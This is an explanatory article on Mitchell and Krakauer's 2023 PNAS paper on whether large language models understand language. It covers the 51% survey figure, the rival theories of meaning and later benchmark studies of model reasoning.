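# Mitchell and Krakauer's 2023 paper on whether large language models understand

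## The paper and the split among researchers that it reported

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the complexity scientist David Krakauer, both of the Santa Fe Institute, wrote *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023), a five-page article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They reviewed a dispute among AI researchers over whether computer systems that learn from text understand the language they produce in anything like the way people do. Mitchell and Krakauer laid out the arguments on each side and suggested that such systems might have their own mode of understanding. To show how divided the field was, they cited a 2022 survey in which 51% of researchers agreed, and 49% disagreed, that a model trained only on text could in some sense understand language.

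### Language models and benchmarks around 2022

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. Engineers train it on very large amounts of text, including much of the web and collections of books. During training, the network receives a passage with a piece hidden and predicts the missing piece. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more probable next time. Researchers call this method self-supervised learning, because the text itself supplies the answers and nobody has to label anything. After an enormous number of these corrections, the network has become what Mitchell and Krakauer call "a complex statistical model" of how words and phrases go together. Developers can train it further on a narrower task or to give the kind of answer users want. To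 write, the model predicts a next word, adds it to the text, and repeats.

The models under discussion in 2022 included OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and two Google models, the conversational LaMDA and the larger PaLM, which had 540 billion. Their developers had not explicitly trained them to reason, but some of their output looked like reasoning, and even the developers had little idea how the models produced it.

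Researchers compared such systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Two standard ones were GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) and its harder successor, SuperGLUE. In one type of item, the system must decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first. In another, it must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did surprisingly well on these tasks, and PaLM often equalled or beat the human scores.

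Results also improved fairly reliably as developers enlarged the networks and fed them more text. Some researchers concluded that no new ideas were needed, and that bigger models, perhaps with images added to the text, would reach human-level understanding. The slogan for this view was "Scale is all you need". In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, the preprint of their article, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) traced it to tweets that Nando de Freitas and Alex Dimakis posted on 14 and 16 May 2022. The survey that Mitchell and Krakauer then cited opened the same month.

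### From preprint to published article

PNAS published the article as a Perspective, a type of essay, and it contains no experiments or new data. The journal received it on 12 October 2022, the same month the preprint appeared, accepted it on 14 February 2023 and published it on 21 March. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, but this had little effect on the text beyond the addition of ChatGPT to the list of example systems.

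The editor was the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute, whom Mitchell and Krakauer quote twice. In the first quotation, Sejnowski compares the arrival of LLMs to a space alien who suddenly appears and can talk to us. In the second, he takes the disagreement among experts as a sign that "our old ideas based on natural intelligence are inadequate", which is close to the article's own conclusion. The editor had already taken this position in print, but both quotations were in the preprint, so they were not added during review.

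The most substantial revision concerns what human understanding consists of. In October Mitchell and Krakauer likened it to building scientific theories, and asked whether LLMs create anything like the compressed "theories" that people rely on. In March they described it in terms of concepts instead, by which they now meant internal mental models of categories, situations, events or oneself that include knowledge of causes. They also added a paragraph conceding that cognitive scientists disagree about how far concepts are innate, how far they depend on having a body, and what language and culture contribute to them. The published standard for understanding is more familiar to psychologists than the earlier one, but hardly more precise.

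They also changed how they handled psychological tests. The preprint lists LLMs' humanlike results on such tests alongside benchmark scores, as evidence that people cite for understanding. In the published version, similar results come later, with a warning that a test can be a good proxy for a general ability in people but a bad one in machines. They now called for new benchmarks and new ways of probing the models' inner workings, and softened a demand for "a new science of intelligence" to a call for extending existing sciences of intelligence.

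Other additions expanded the descriptions of the two camps. They included a quotation on the theory that a word's meaning comes from its role among other concepts, and the example of a tickle, which no LLM has felt. The sentence about the survey did not change, nor did the conclusion that AI research may have created "new modes of understanding", which Mitchell and Krakauer had reached before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

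### Where the 51% comes from

The figure comes from the NLP Community Metasurvey, which Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*. NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that tries to enable machines to work with human language, and Quanta Magazine (2025) calls it "ground zero" for the emergence of LLMs. Mitchell and Krakauer did not conduct a poll themselves. The abstract of their published version begins "We survey a current, heated debate", but "survey" here means "review", not "poll".

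The survey ran from May to June 2022. Its organisers, most of them at New York University and the University of Washington, took the idea from a survey of philosophers. They showed each respondent opinionated statements and offered four answers: agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree and disagree. There was no neutral option, and they told respondents to choose a "weakly" answer even if they leaned only slightly one way. Anyone who could not take a side could call the question ill-posed, say they knew too little or decline to answer. Respondents then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree, which is the "meta" part of the survey.

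The statement on understanding is that "some generative model trained only on text", given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Michael and colleagues left "understand" undefined because any definition would have settled the matter in advance for part of the audience. They asked people to answer according to how the community *should* use the word. Many respondents complained that this made the questions harder, but only 3–5% rejected any of the questions on understanding as ill-posed.

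Agreeing with this statement commits a respondent to very little. One model is enough, and it need not exist yet, since "could" covers anything that someone might build with unlimited resources. "Some non-trivial sense" also lets the respondent choose a modest sense. A researcher who believed that GPT-3 understood nothing could agree without contradiction. Disagreement is a much stronger position, since taken literally it means that no amount of text or computing could ever produce understanding in any non-trivial sense. If anything, it is more surprising that 49% of those who took a side disagreed than that 51% agreed.

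It is doubtful that all the respondents meant their answers literally. In the peer-reviewed version of *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) suspect that people answered fairly quickly and may have swapped a hard question for an easier one. They also suggest reading the answers as something between belief and signalling, since a respondent may recognise a statement as typical of a known camp and vote for or against the camp.

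Mitchell and Krakauer mistakenly attribute the result to "480 people responding". That is the number who completed the survey, which the organisers had aimed at active researchers, defined as people with at least two papers in the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in the preceding three years. Of the 480, 327 met that condition, about 5% of the 6,323 people who did so worldwide. Michael and colleagues report results only for the 327, and they calculate percentages only from those who took a side. Neither version of their paper, including the appendices, contains the number who took a side on this statement or the result among all 480. They report that non-answers were below 20% for every statement, so the figure must be based on roughly 260 to 327 people, of whom some 130 to 170 agreed. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of five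 or six percentage points in each direction, so nobody can tell from the result which side was ahead among active researchers as a whole.

### The neighbouring answers

Three other statements in the survey help to interpret the split.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| A model also trained on images, sensor data and the like could understand language | 67% | 60% |
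| Text-only tests can measure how far a model understands language | 36% | 47% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |

The rise from 51% to 67% suggests that a fair number of researchers doubted that text alone was enough to learn from, but had no objection to the idea of machine understanding as such. Going by the 36% figure, some evidently believed that a model could learn to understand from text, but that a text-only test could not establish that it had. This was awkward for a field whose standard benchmarks had "language understanding" in their names.

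The last row concerns a strong version of "Scale is all you need". Respondents expected almost half of their colleagues to accept it, but 17% did, the widest gap between guess and result in the survey. On the question about understanding, the average guess was almost exactly right, and Michael and colleagues conclude that the community knew it was divided. That conclusion calls for some caution, because people who have no idea tend to guess near the middle, and the actual result was near the middle.

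Respondents who agreed that a text-only model could understand were more likely to see recent work as progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, flexible competence comparable to a human's (a rank correlation of 0.42). They were less likely to think that NLP would need explicit linguistic structure (−0.38). These correlations are moderate at best, and the organisers warn against using them to sort individuals into two camps.

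### Who answered

In the survey, 58% of men and 37% of women agreed with the statement on text-only models, as did 61% of respondents in the United States and 31% in Europe. These large differences make the composition of the sample important, and it was lopsided. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the ACL's members, while people in Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents but 26% of members. The share of women, 25%, was roughly in line with the ACL's own figures. More than three quarters of respondents followed NLP discussions on Twitter, 37% had heard of the survey there, and 73% worked or studied at universities.

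Michael and colleagues chose not to reweight the answers because they had no reliable data on the make-up of their target group, and the few respondents from Asia may have differed from their colleagues at home. That was sensible, but the group most inclined to agree was heavily overrepresented, so a sample in proportion to the ACL's membership might well have put agreement below half.

None of this changes the finding that researchers were divided in the spring of 2022 over what is possible in principle. Mitchell and Krakauer correctly describe the statement as being about whether LLMs could ever understand. But they offer it as a measure of the "stark divisions" between people who hold that present networks truly understand language and people who deny it, and the statement does not separate those two groups. Both someone who believed LaMDA understood language and someone who doubted it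 but would not rule out a successor doing so could agree with the statement.

Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023), in *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, cite the Perspective as "a recent survey" and write that half of the community is willing to attribute non-trivial understanding to LLMs. They say the other half attributes the appearance of understanding to the Eliza effect, the human tendency to credit a machine with understanding because its language seems humanlike. The survey statement mentioned neither existing LLMs nor the Eliza effect. The news site The Decoder reported that 49% "see no signs of this", as if the question had been about present evidence. The survey's organisers made this mistake easy by labelling the item "LMs understand language", although respondents saw only the full sentence.

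### Later surveys

No later survey of researchers appears to have included the same statement, although the organisers said in 2023 that opinions might have changed since GPT-4. A 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence dealt with AGI. The closest thing to a follow-up is *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), which reports 303 complete responses collected between November 2024 and January 2025. The respondents came from NLP, machine learning, neuroscience, linguistics and other fields, and most worked at universities.

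Højer and colleagues asked whether *current* LLM-based systems are *intelligent*, and 29% of respondents agreed. The criteria for intelligence that respondents chose most often were generalisation, adaptability and reasoning, and between 54% and 59% said that current systems lacked each of these. Respondents were less sceptical about future systems built on similar technology, a question somewhat closer to the one from 2022. The difference between 51% and 29% is not evidence that researchers had become more sceptical of LLMs, because a person could agree that some text-trained model might one day understand language and still deny that the systems of 2024 were intelligent.

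## Three views: models understand, they do not, or they understand in their own way

Mitchell and Krakauer gave each camp about a paragraph, made up mostly of short quotations. The writers they quoted were more cautious in the original works than those paragraphs suggest. Most of them credit language models with some ability, and much of their disagreement is over whether to call it "understanding".

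### Conversations with LaMDA

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argued most confidently that models understand. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022), he described his conversations with LaMDA at a time when few outsiders could use such a system. In one conversation, he told it a story in which Alice puts her glasses in a drawer and leaves the room, and Bob moves them under a sofa cushion while she is away. He asked where Alice would look first. LaMDA answered that she would try the drawer, although Bob had hidden the glasses under the cushion. Answering correctly requires distinguishing what Alice believes from what is true, which psychologists regard as part of "theory of mind".

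He also told LaMDA that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", and asked what broke. LaMDA answered that the bottle did. When he changed the sentence to say he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball, LaMDA answered that the violin broke. The two sentences have the same grammar, so the answer depends on knowing which things are fragile.

Agüera y Arcas did not take LaMDA's remarks about itself seriously. When it named Crete as its favourite island, he called this bullshitting and pointed out that its developers had rewarded it for specific answers to such questions. He challenges sceptics to describe a test that separates real understanding from "fake understanding", or else drop the distinction. In his view, concepts simply are "patterns of correlation, association, and generalization", and it does not matter whether a network learns them from eyes, fingertips or text.

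The standard reply is the Eliza effect, the tendency to credit machines with understanding they lack. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a simple chatbot called ELIZA, and people became attached to it even when they knew what it was. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), explain that this happens so easily because listeners always supply much of the meaning in a conversation. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the person works out that this means a hand inside the coat. People interpret a machine's sentences in the same way, and then credit the machine with the meaning they supplied.

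The Eliza effect is a good reason to discount the feeling that somebody is there, which Agüera y Arcas admitted was hard to shake. It is not evidence that understanding is absent, because a machine that did understand would give people the same feeling. The sceptics, as Mitchell and Krakauer report them, go too far in holding that anyone who attributes understanding to an LLM is a victim of the effect. LaMDA's answer about the glasses was correct whatever anyone felt about it, but it is weak evidence of understanding because it comes from a single exchange, on a kind of puzzle that psychologists have written about for decades.

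### The octopus and the argument from form

Bender and Koller, both computational linguists, argued that a model's ability to converse well cannot settle whether it understands. They distinguish form, the observable marks or sounds of language, from meaning, which they define as a relation M ⊆ E × I. This relation is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, roughly what a speaker uses the expression to convey. Understanding means recovering i from e. A model trained only on text is given many expressions but no intents, so in their view it has no data from which to learn the relation.

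Their thought experiment has become the best known in the debate. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and message each other through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how B will respond to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

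The octopus handles small talk well because a reply only has to fit what came before. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments. The octopus does not know what a coconut or a rope is, but it has noticed that B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" after similar messages, so it sends that. A is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller write that this request would expose the octopus if A survived long enough to notice.

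Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a 2019 model, how to fend off a bear with sticks, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Any leading chatbot of 2026 can give sensible advice, so their argument has not held up as a forecast of behaviour. However, developers no longer train those chatbots only to predict text, so their success does not refute the claim that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone.

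Bender and Koller limit their claim by allowing that a system could learn meaning from text combined with images or records of interaction, to the extent that those data reflect what speakers intend. In another of their examples, a model has read all the Java code on the website GitHub but has never seen a program run, and must work out what a program will output. Colleagues pointed out that this code includes unit tests, which list inputs with their expected outputs. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner able to recognise and interpret such tests would have partial access to meaning. This concession weakens their argument more than they allow, because ordinary text is also full of reports of what people wanted, what they did and what happened next.

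### Meaning from a word's role

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) dispute the argument's definition of meaning. They defend conceptual role theory, the view that a word's meaning comes mainly from how its concept relates to other concepts.

Their example is a postage stamp. Most people picture a small piece of printed paper, but a country could make its stamps of clear glass, or sell them online and never print them. A stamp for a very large parcel could be bigger than a house. Intelligent ants might use a scent. Nobody has considered all these cases in advance, yet people recognise each of them as a stamp, so the word's meaning cannot be fixed by a list of the objects it refers to. The cases all share a role, in which someone pays for the thing and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. The concept therefore depends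 on "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and it changes when they do. Once credit cards counted as payment, everyone knew without being told that they could buy stamps with one.

On this theory, a language model has acquired part of the concept of a stamp if it predicts that people probably put stamps on letters to have them delivered. Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn such roles from text because the roles helped produce the text, much as we can infer gravity from the moon's movements. They do not claim that models acquire every part of a concept. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, for example, but people used the word "water" meaningfully long before anyone knew its chemical composition.

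Bender and Koller's definition of meaning concerns communicative intents, which they say can be about abstract or imaginary things. Piantadosi and Hill's reply treats them as holding that meaning is reference to objects, so its examples of words with no object to refer to, such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", do not quite count against them. Piantadosi and Hill answer the point about intent separately, by arguing that a model's sentences come from internal states with conceptual roles, but this argument is only as strong as the evidence that the states have those roles.

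*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) raises a further difficulty. Conceptual role theory traditionally requires sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from them, so it is not enough for a network to place related words close together. The word "and" is the easiest case, since it refers to nothing and its role consists of simple rules: from "A" and "B" one may infer "A and B", and from "A and B" one may infer either part. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) maintains that even "and" means nothing when an LLM produces it. Under conceptual role theory, the answer depends on whether the model reasons with the word or merely puts it in the right places, and the definition of meaning does not settle which it does.

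### Tickles, dictionaries and grandmothers

In Mitchell and Krakauer's example, people know what "tickle" means because they have bodies, while an LLM can connect the word only to other words.

People learn a great deal from words too. Agüera y Arcas quotes Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf and wrote in 1929 that she had a colour scheme of her own, in which pink was like "a baby's cheek, or a gentle southern breeze". But Keller could feel a cheek and a breeze, so her colour words were connected through other words to sensation, which a model trained on text alone lacks.

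The cognitive scientist Harnad (2025) makes this point with dictionaries in *Language writ large*. In 1990 he posed the problem of grounding, which is how words connect to what they stand for. A dictionary can be treated as a network, with an arrow from each word to every word it helps define. Harnad and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words from which a reader could reach all the others through definitions, and found that it has about 1,000 words. Someone who has connected those words to the world through the senses could, in principle, learn the rest by reading. An LLM has connected none of them to the world, and Harnad argues that definitions cannot help it because grounding has to start outside language.

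Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, sets out the best answer to this, without committing to it. Her readers have never met or seen her grandmother, Jean Pavlick, but the name still refers to her because they got it from someone who knew her. By the same reasoning, a model that reads what people have written about red things is part of a chain that leads back to red things. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) a similar argument that models may inherit reference from the community whose texts they learn from. Harnad agrees that a model's words depend on the experience of the people who wrote its training data, but he calls that parasitic and compares the model to a dictionary. Pavlick's readers also knew beforehand what a grandmother was. The inheritance argument can explain how a model's word "tickle" refers to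 tickles, but not how the model could know what a tickle feels like.

Pavlick concludes that the question is open and largely empirical. If grounding matters, a system that has it should represent concepts differently from one that does not, and researchers can look for the difference. A person lost in the woods who learns which way north and east are can work out south and west. Pavlick and a colleague tested language models in a similar way, giving them a few examples that linked colour words to actual colours and testing them on other colours. After seeing the primary and secondary colours and 54 shades of pink and red, the largest models matched distant colours such as navy to the right word at a rate well above chance but far from perfect. The result suggests that the models had learned much of how colours relate to each other from text. Pavlick says that it would take further work to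 show that they use those relations as people do.

### Shallow understanding

In August 2022 the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, published *AI and the limits of language*, an essay that Mitchell and Krakauer quote at length. Browning and LeCun argue that language itself limits what models can learn from it. Language is good at expressing separate objects and their relations in abstract terms, but bad at expressing irregular shapes, movements and practical skill. For example, reading a score, hearing the music and being able to play it are all different. People can say a lot in a few words because they share unspoken knowledge of the world. They conclude that a system that learns only from language receives a small part of human knowledge, and that more text will not supply the rest.

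Browning and LeCun write that predicting text brings "some genuine understanding", and they see little point in restricting how the word is used. Mitchell and Krakauer wrongly list their essay among works arguing that LLMs "cannot possess understanding". Browning and LeCun compare LLMs to students who have learned a subject's jargon but can't do anything with it. Piantadosi and Hill also think that models have some parts of human meaning and lack others, so on this point the two sides differ mainly in how much they think is missing and whether text could ever supply it.

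Some of the essay's evidence concerned the limits of 2022 models rather than the limits of language. Browning and LeCun mention that a model could remember only about a paragraph and could explain long division but not do it. Developers have since overcome both limits. The argument about unspoken knowledge still applies, but only to systems that learn from text alone. LeCun has not changed his mind. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience in April 2026 that systems that manipulate language fool people into thinking they are smart. He has a professional stake in the matter, since the biographical note in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026) lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs.

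### Models as libraries

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, whom Mitchell and Krakauer cite only as "another scholar", rejects the question. She sees an LLM as a way to access what other people have written, like a library, and thinks that asking whether it understands makes no more sense than asking whether a card catalogue does. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) base this view on the difference between passing on what people already know and discovering something new by acting on the world and revising one's beliefs. They argue that nothing in the training of language models is designed for discovery.

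They tested this by asking how to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is the object most associated with a compass, but the teapot has a round bottom that can be traced. On such problems, children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time, GPT-4 76% and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, 9%. The gap to the children shrank from 76 percentage points with the older model to 9 with GPT-4, so the older model's low score looks more like a limit of early systems than a limit on what a "library" can do.

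In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) widen the comparison to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense what millions of people know into a usable form. They accept that an artificial system could one day find things out as people do, but deny that large models do this or would do it if they were bigger. Shalizi (2025), one of the four authors, describes LLMs less as minds than as "a new form of information retrieval".

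The comparison is a useful reminder of where the models' knowledge comes from, but a less convincing reason to dismiss the question of understanding, because a catalogue does not work out where Alice will look for her glasses. Yiu and colleagues also count reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and learns from the result, among truth-seeking methods. Developers now use it heavily to train language models, so the contrast no longer cleanly separates these models from agents.

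### Concepts, and three questions

Mitchell and Krakauer's own standard is stricter than most of these. They hold that human understanding rests on causal concepts, which let people predict, draw analogies, imagine how things could have gone differently, test ideas by intervening in the world, and explain themselves to others. They judged that the LLMs of the time showed only "limited sparks" of these abilities.

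Mitchell and Krakauer use the history of astronomy as their model for how understanding grows. Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets with epicycles, circles that move along larger circles. Kepler replaced these with ellipses, which were simpler. Newton then explained the ellipses by gravity, replacing a long description with a short statement of a cause. Understanding of this kind, they write, needs little data, uses economical models, makes clear what causes what and comes with a strong feel for mechanism. The example is a favorable one, because the route from Ptolemy to Newton took about 1,500 years and a great many observations, and plenty of people who understand their own language well could not give a causal account of anything so complicated.

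From this standard they derive three questions:

1. Is it a category error to speak of understanding in an LLM, because the model links words only to other words and not to physical, social or mental experience?
2. Do LLMs, or will their near successors, form something like human concepts without physical experience, and do larger models form better ones?
3. If they do not, can enormous systems of statistical correlations do the same work as understanding, or even make possible kinds of reasoning that people cannot reach?

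Gopnik would answer yes to the question about a category error, and Bender and Koller would agree for models that learn from text alone. Piantadosi and Hill think that models already form concepts in part. Agüera y Arcas would reject the distinction between concepts and correlations that the last two questions depend on. Mitchell and Krakauer do not choose between these views, but they add that if correlations were enough for understanding, it might no longer make sense to call them "spurious" or to call a solution that uses them a shortcut.

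### Distinct modes of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that if a system succeeds by using correlations on a scale no person could manage, "perhaps this could be considered a novel form of 'understanding'". They compare such new modes of understanding to new species in a zoo, and expect different modes to suit different problems, as species suit different environments. They expect large statistical models to do best where a problem requires huge amounts of recorded knowledge and performance matters most, and people to do best where little is known but the causes are strong. Science would then have to work out how each mode operates and how to combine them.

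Their examples are two DeepMind systems, AlphaZero, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Experts have described both as having an "alien" intuition. Neither is a language model, and AlphaZero fits the proposed division of labour poorly because it learned by playing against itself, not from human games. Piantadosi and Hill point out that AlphaFold often leaves room for a zinc ion in exactly the right place, with the surrounding parts of the protein correctly arranged, although it has never been shown one. They take this as a sign that a network can infer hidden facts about chemistry from its data, which would make its understanding less alien. Mitchell and Krakauer give no rule for telling a new mode of understanding from great skill without understanding.

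Krakauer was more definite in an interview six days after publication, Nautilus' *Does GPT-4 Really Understand What We're Saying?* (2023). He distinguished two senses of understanding. One is coordination, as when someone asks for a spoon and gets it. The other, constructive understanding, is more demanding, as when a student learns calculus and then uses it on a problem that the teacher never mentioned. Krakauer said that language models coordinate with us but "probably" do not understand constructively. This distinction is easier to test than the paper's proposal. It also ranks coordination below constructive understanding, whereas the paper's comparison to species in a zoo implies only that kinds of understanding differ.

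Mitchell and Krakauer sounded more sceptical in the Santa Fe Institute's news item on the paper than they had in PNAS. Mitchell said that LLMs "have the appearance of understanding but do not have experiences", and that having a body is fundamental to human intelligence. Krakauer called the models "a kind of steampunk mechanical library" and warned against confusing having such a tool with understanding. His view is close to Gopnik's. Mitchell also said that they had wanted to report what people were talking about, which may explain the paper's milder tone.

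Krakauer later answered, in Nautilus, a question that the paper had left open. When people hear that a trolley is rolling downhill towards a cat, he said, they form a small physical model of the scene and ask about friction or the wheels. GPT-4, he said, "doesn't have a physics model". He allowed that one might be implicit in its training text, but said that GPT-4 does not access it and would make one up if asked for the model behind its answer. Krakauer offered no measurements to support this claim about what happens inside the network.

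## What tests and the models' inner workings show

Researchers can, in principle, check Krakauer's claim about GPT-4 by measuring what happens inside a network. When he and Mitchell wrote their article, though, people who thought models understood language relied largely on benchmark scores. Mitchell and Krakauer doubted that a good score showed understanding and gave one worked example.

### How BERT passed a test of argument

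Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of a benchmark called the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each item contains a short argument and two statements, and the system has to choose the statement that is consistent with the argument. In the item they reproduce, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. One statement is that grand theft auto is a felony, and the other is that it is not. The first is consistent with the argument, because the car thief is relevant to felons' voting rights only if car thieves are felons.

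BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored at best 77% on this task, three points below the average for people with no training in it. The score surprised Niven and Kao, who explained it in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019). Certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict which one was correct, so a system could do well without considering the argument. When they altered the dataset so that these words no longer helped, BERT and all the other models they tested fell to chance, which is 50% with two options.

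This is a case of shortcut learning, in which a system solves test items by using accidental regularities in the data instead of the ability the test is meant to measure. The scores come from 2019 models and don't show how current ones would perform, but the reasoning is still worth following. Niven and Kao identified a specific shortcut and removed it, and if BERT's score had held up, their explanation would have been wrong.

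### Whether any score could count

Mitchell and Krakauer went further and suggested that, for models of this size or their near successors, "any such assessment" may contain correlations complex enough to allow near-perfect performance without humanlike understanding. This is reasonable as a warning, because a model trained on billions or trillions of words can pick up patterns that no test designer would notice, and removing one of them does not rule out others.

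But if sceptics attributed every good score to some unidentified correlation, no result could refute them, because researchers can't remove a correlation they haven't identified. Mitchell and Krakauer offered this explanation only as a possibility, and it applies to scores, which are not the only evidence. A sceptic who specifies the correlation has to predict that the model will fail on items where it doesn't hold. Researchers can also ask a model to state its rule along with its answer, make it use the same rule in several ways, or examine its internal computation.

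Tests borrowed from psychology need particular care because they rest on assumptions about how people think. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specific to AI instead. Mitchell keeps the methods of psychology but applies them more strictly.

### Mitchell's six principles

She set out this approach in *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"* (2025), a lecture at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and then in an essay based on it, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Babies and animals cannot explain how they think either, so psychologists have long experience of testing minds unlike those of human adults. Mitchell draws six principles from their work:

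1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in whatever you are testing.
2. Doubt every explanation, including your own, and run control experiments for the alternatives.
3. Vary the test items to find out whether an ability is robust and general.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a result.
5. Distinguish competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it on a particular test.
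6. Study the errors, and value negative results.

Mitchell considers control experiments perhaps the most important item on the list, and says AI researchers largely ignore them. Her example is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with its hooves. A 1904 study concluded that the ability was genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst later showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the horse could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been stopping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression.

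Psychologists scrutinize claims about people just as closely. In 2007 a team reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet climb a hill over one that pushed it down. A second team noticed that the climbing puppet bounced only in the helping scene, and found that infants chose whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

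Changing the test items has exposed weaknesses in language models too. Mitchell and Martha Lewis studied puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, how should pqrs change?", on which GPT-3 had done about as well as people. When they reordered some letters of the alphabet or used symbols in place of letters, people did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a similar experiment from 2025, in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis somebody picked were rather small. Every model they tested did much worse. Both findings are about older models and may not hold for the models of late 2026.

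A model can have more competence than its performance on a test shows. Some small language models assign higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, but do badly when a researcher asks them to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. They have some grammatical ability and fail at the task for other reasons.

### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

Mitchell's group has applied these ideas to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the computer scientist François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet meant ARC to measure a humanlike ability to reason about new problems from a few basic ideas, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. An early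 version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on one set of these puzzles, which many people saw as a breakthrough.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC, to find out how models got their answers. Mitchell is a co-author of the study, which was first released in October 2025 under another title. ConceptARC has 480 test items, 30 for each of 16 basic concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The study tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received the grids as tables of numbers, with one number for each colour, and had to produce the new grid and write down the rule in words.

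The researchers sorted the rules by hand into intended rules, unintended rules that happened to fit the examples, and wrong rules. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but it depended on the numbers that stood for the colours, which the researchers had intended to be arbitrary.

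| Solver and input | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3, numbers | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, numbers | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, numbers | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People, pictures | 73% | about 7% |

The models in the table used a medium amount of reasoning and had access to the programming language Python. The results show that o3's score, slightly above the human one, overstated how often it had found the intended idea, but that most correct answers did not come from the kind of shortcut BERT used. The stated rule matched the grid the model produced in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, so the rules were probably a fair guide to how the models had solved the puzzles.

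The comparison with people is weaker than it looks in the table. The human data came from an earlier study, and about 19% of the rules that went with people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all those had been unintended or wrong, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw pictures, so they could not have used the number codes as a shortcut. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the numerical version. They reply that other researchers had used scores on this version to claim humanlike abstraction, and that this claim does not follow from the scores.

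The models did far worse with pictures, and their scores understated what they had grasped. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the items but produced the correct grid for only 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid in the image, an error that has little to do with abstract reasoning.

### Using one rule in five ways

A person who understands a rule can usually do more with it than answer one question. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, September 2026) tests whether models can do the same. The name alludes to "Potemkin understanding", other researchers' term for a false appearance of understanding. For each ARC puzzle, a model has to write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

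Five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, gave the correct grid for 63% to 89% of 400 public puzzles. They passed all five of the other tests on 21% to 58% of those puzzles, but on only 1% to 8% of 50 new puzzles that the researchers made.

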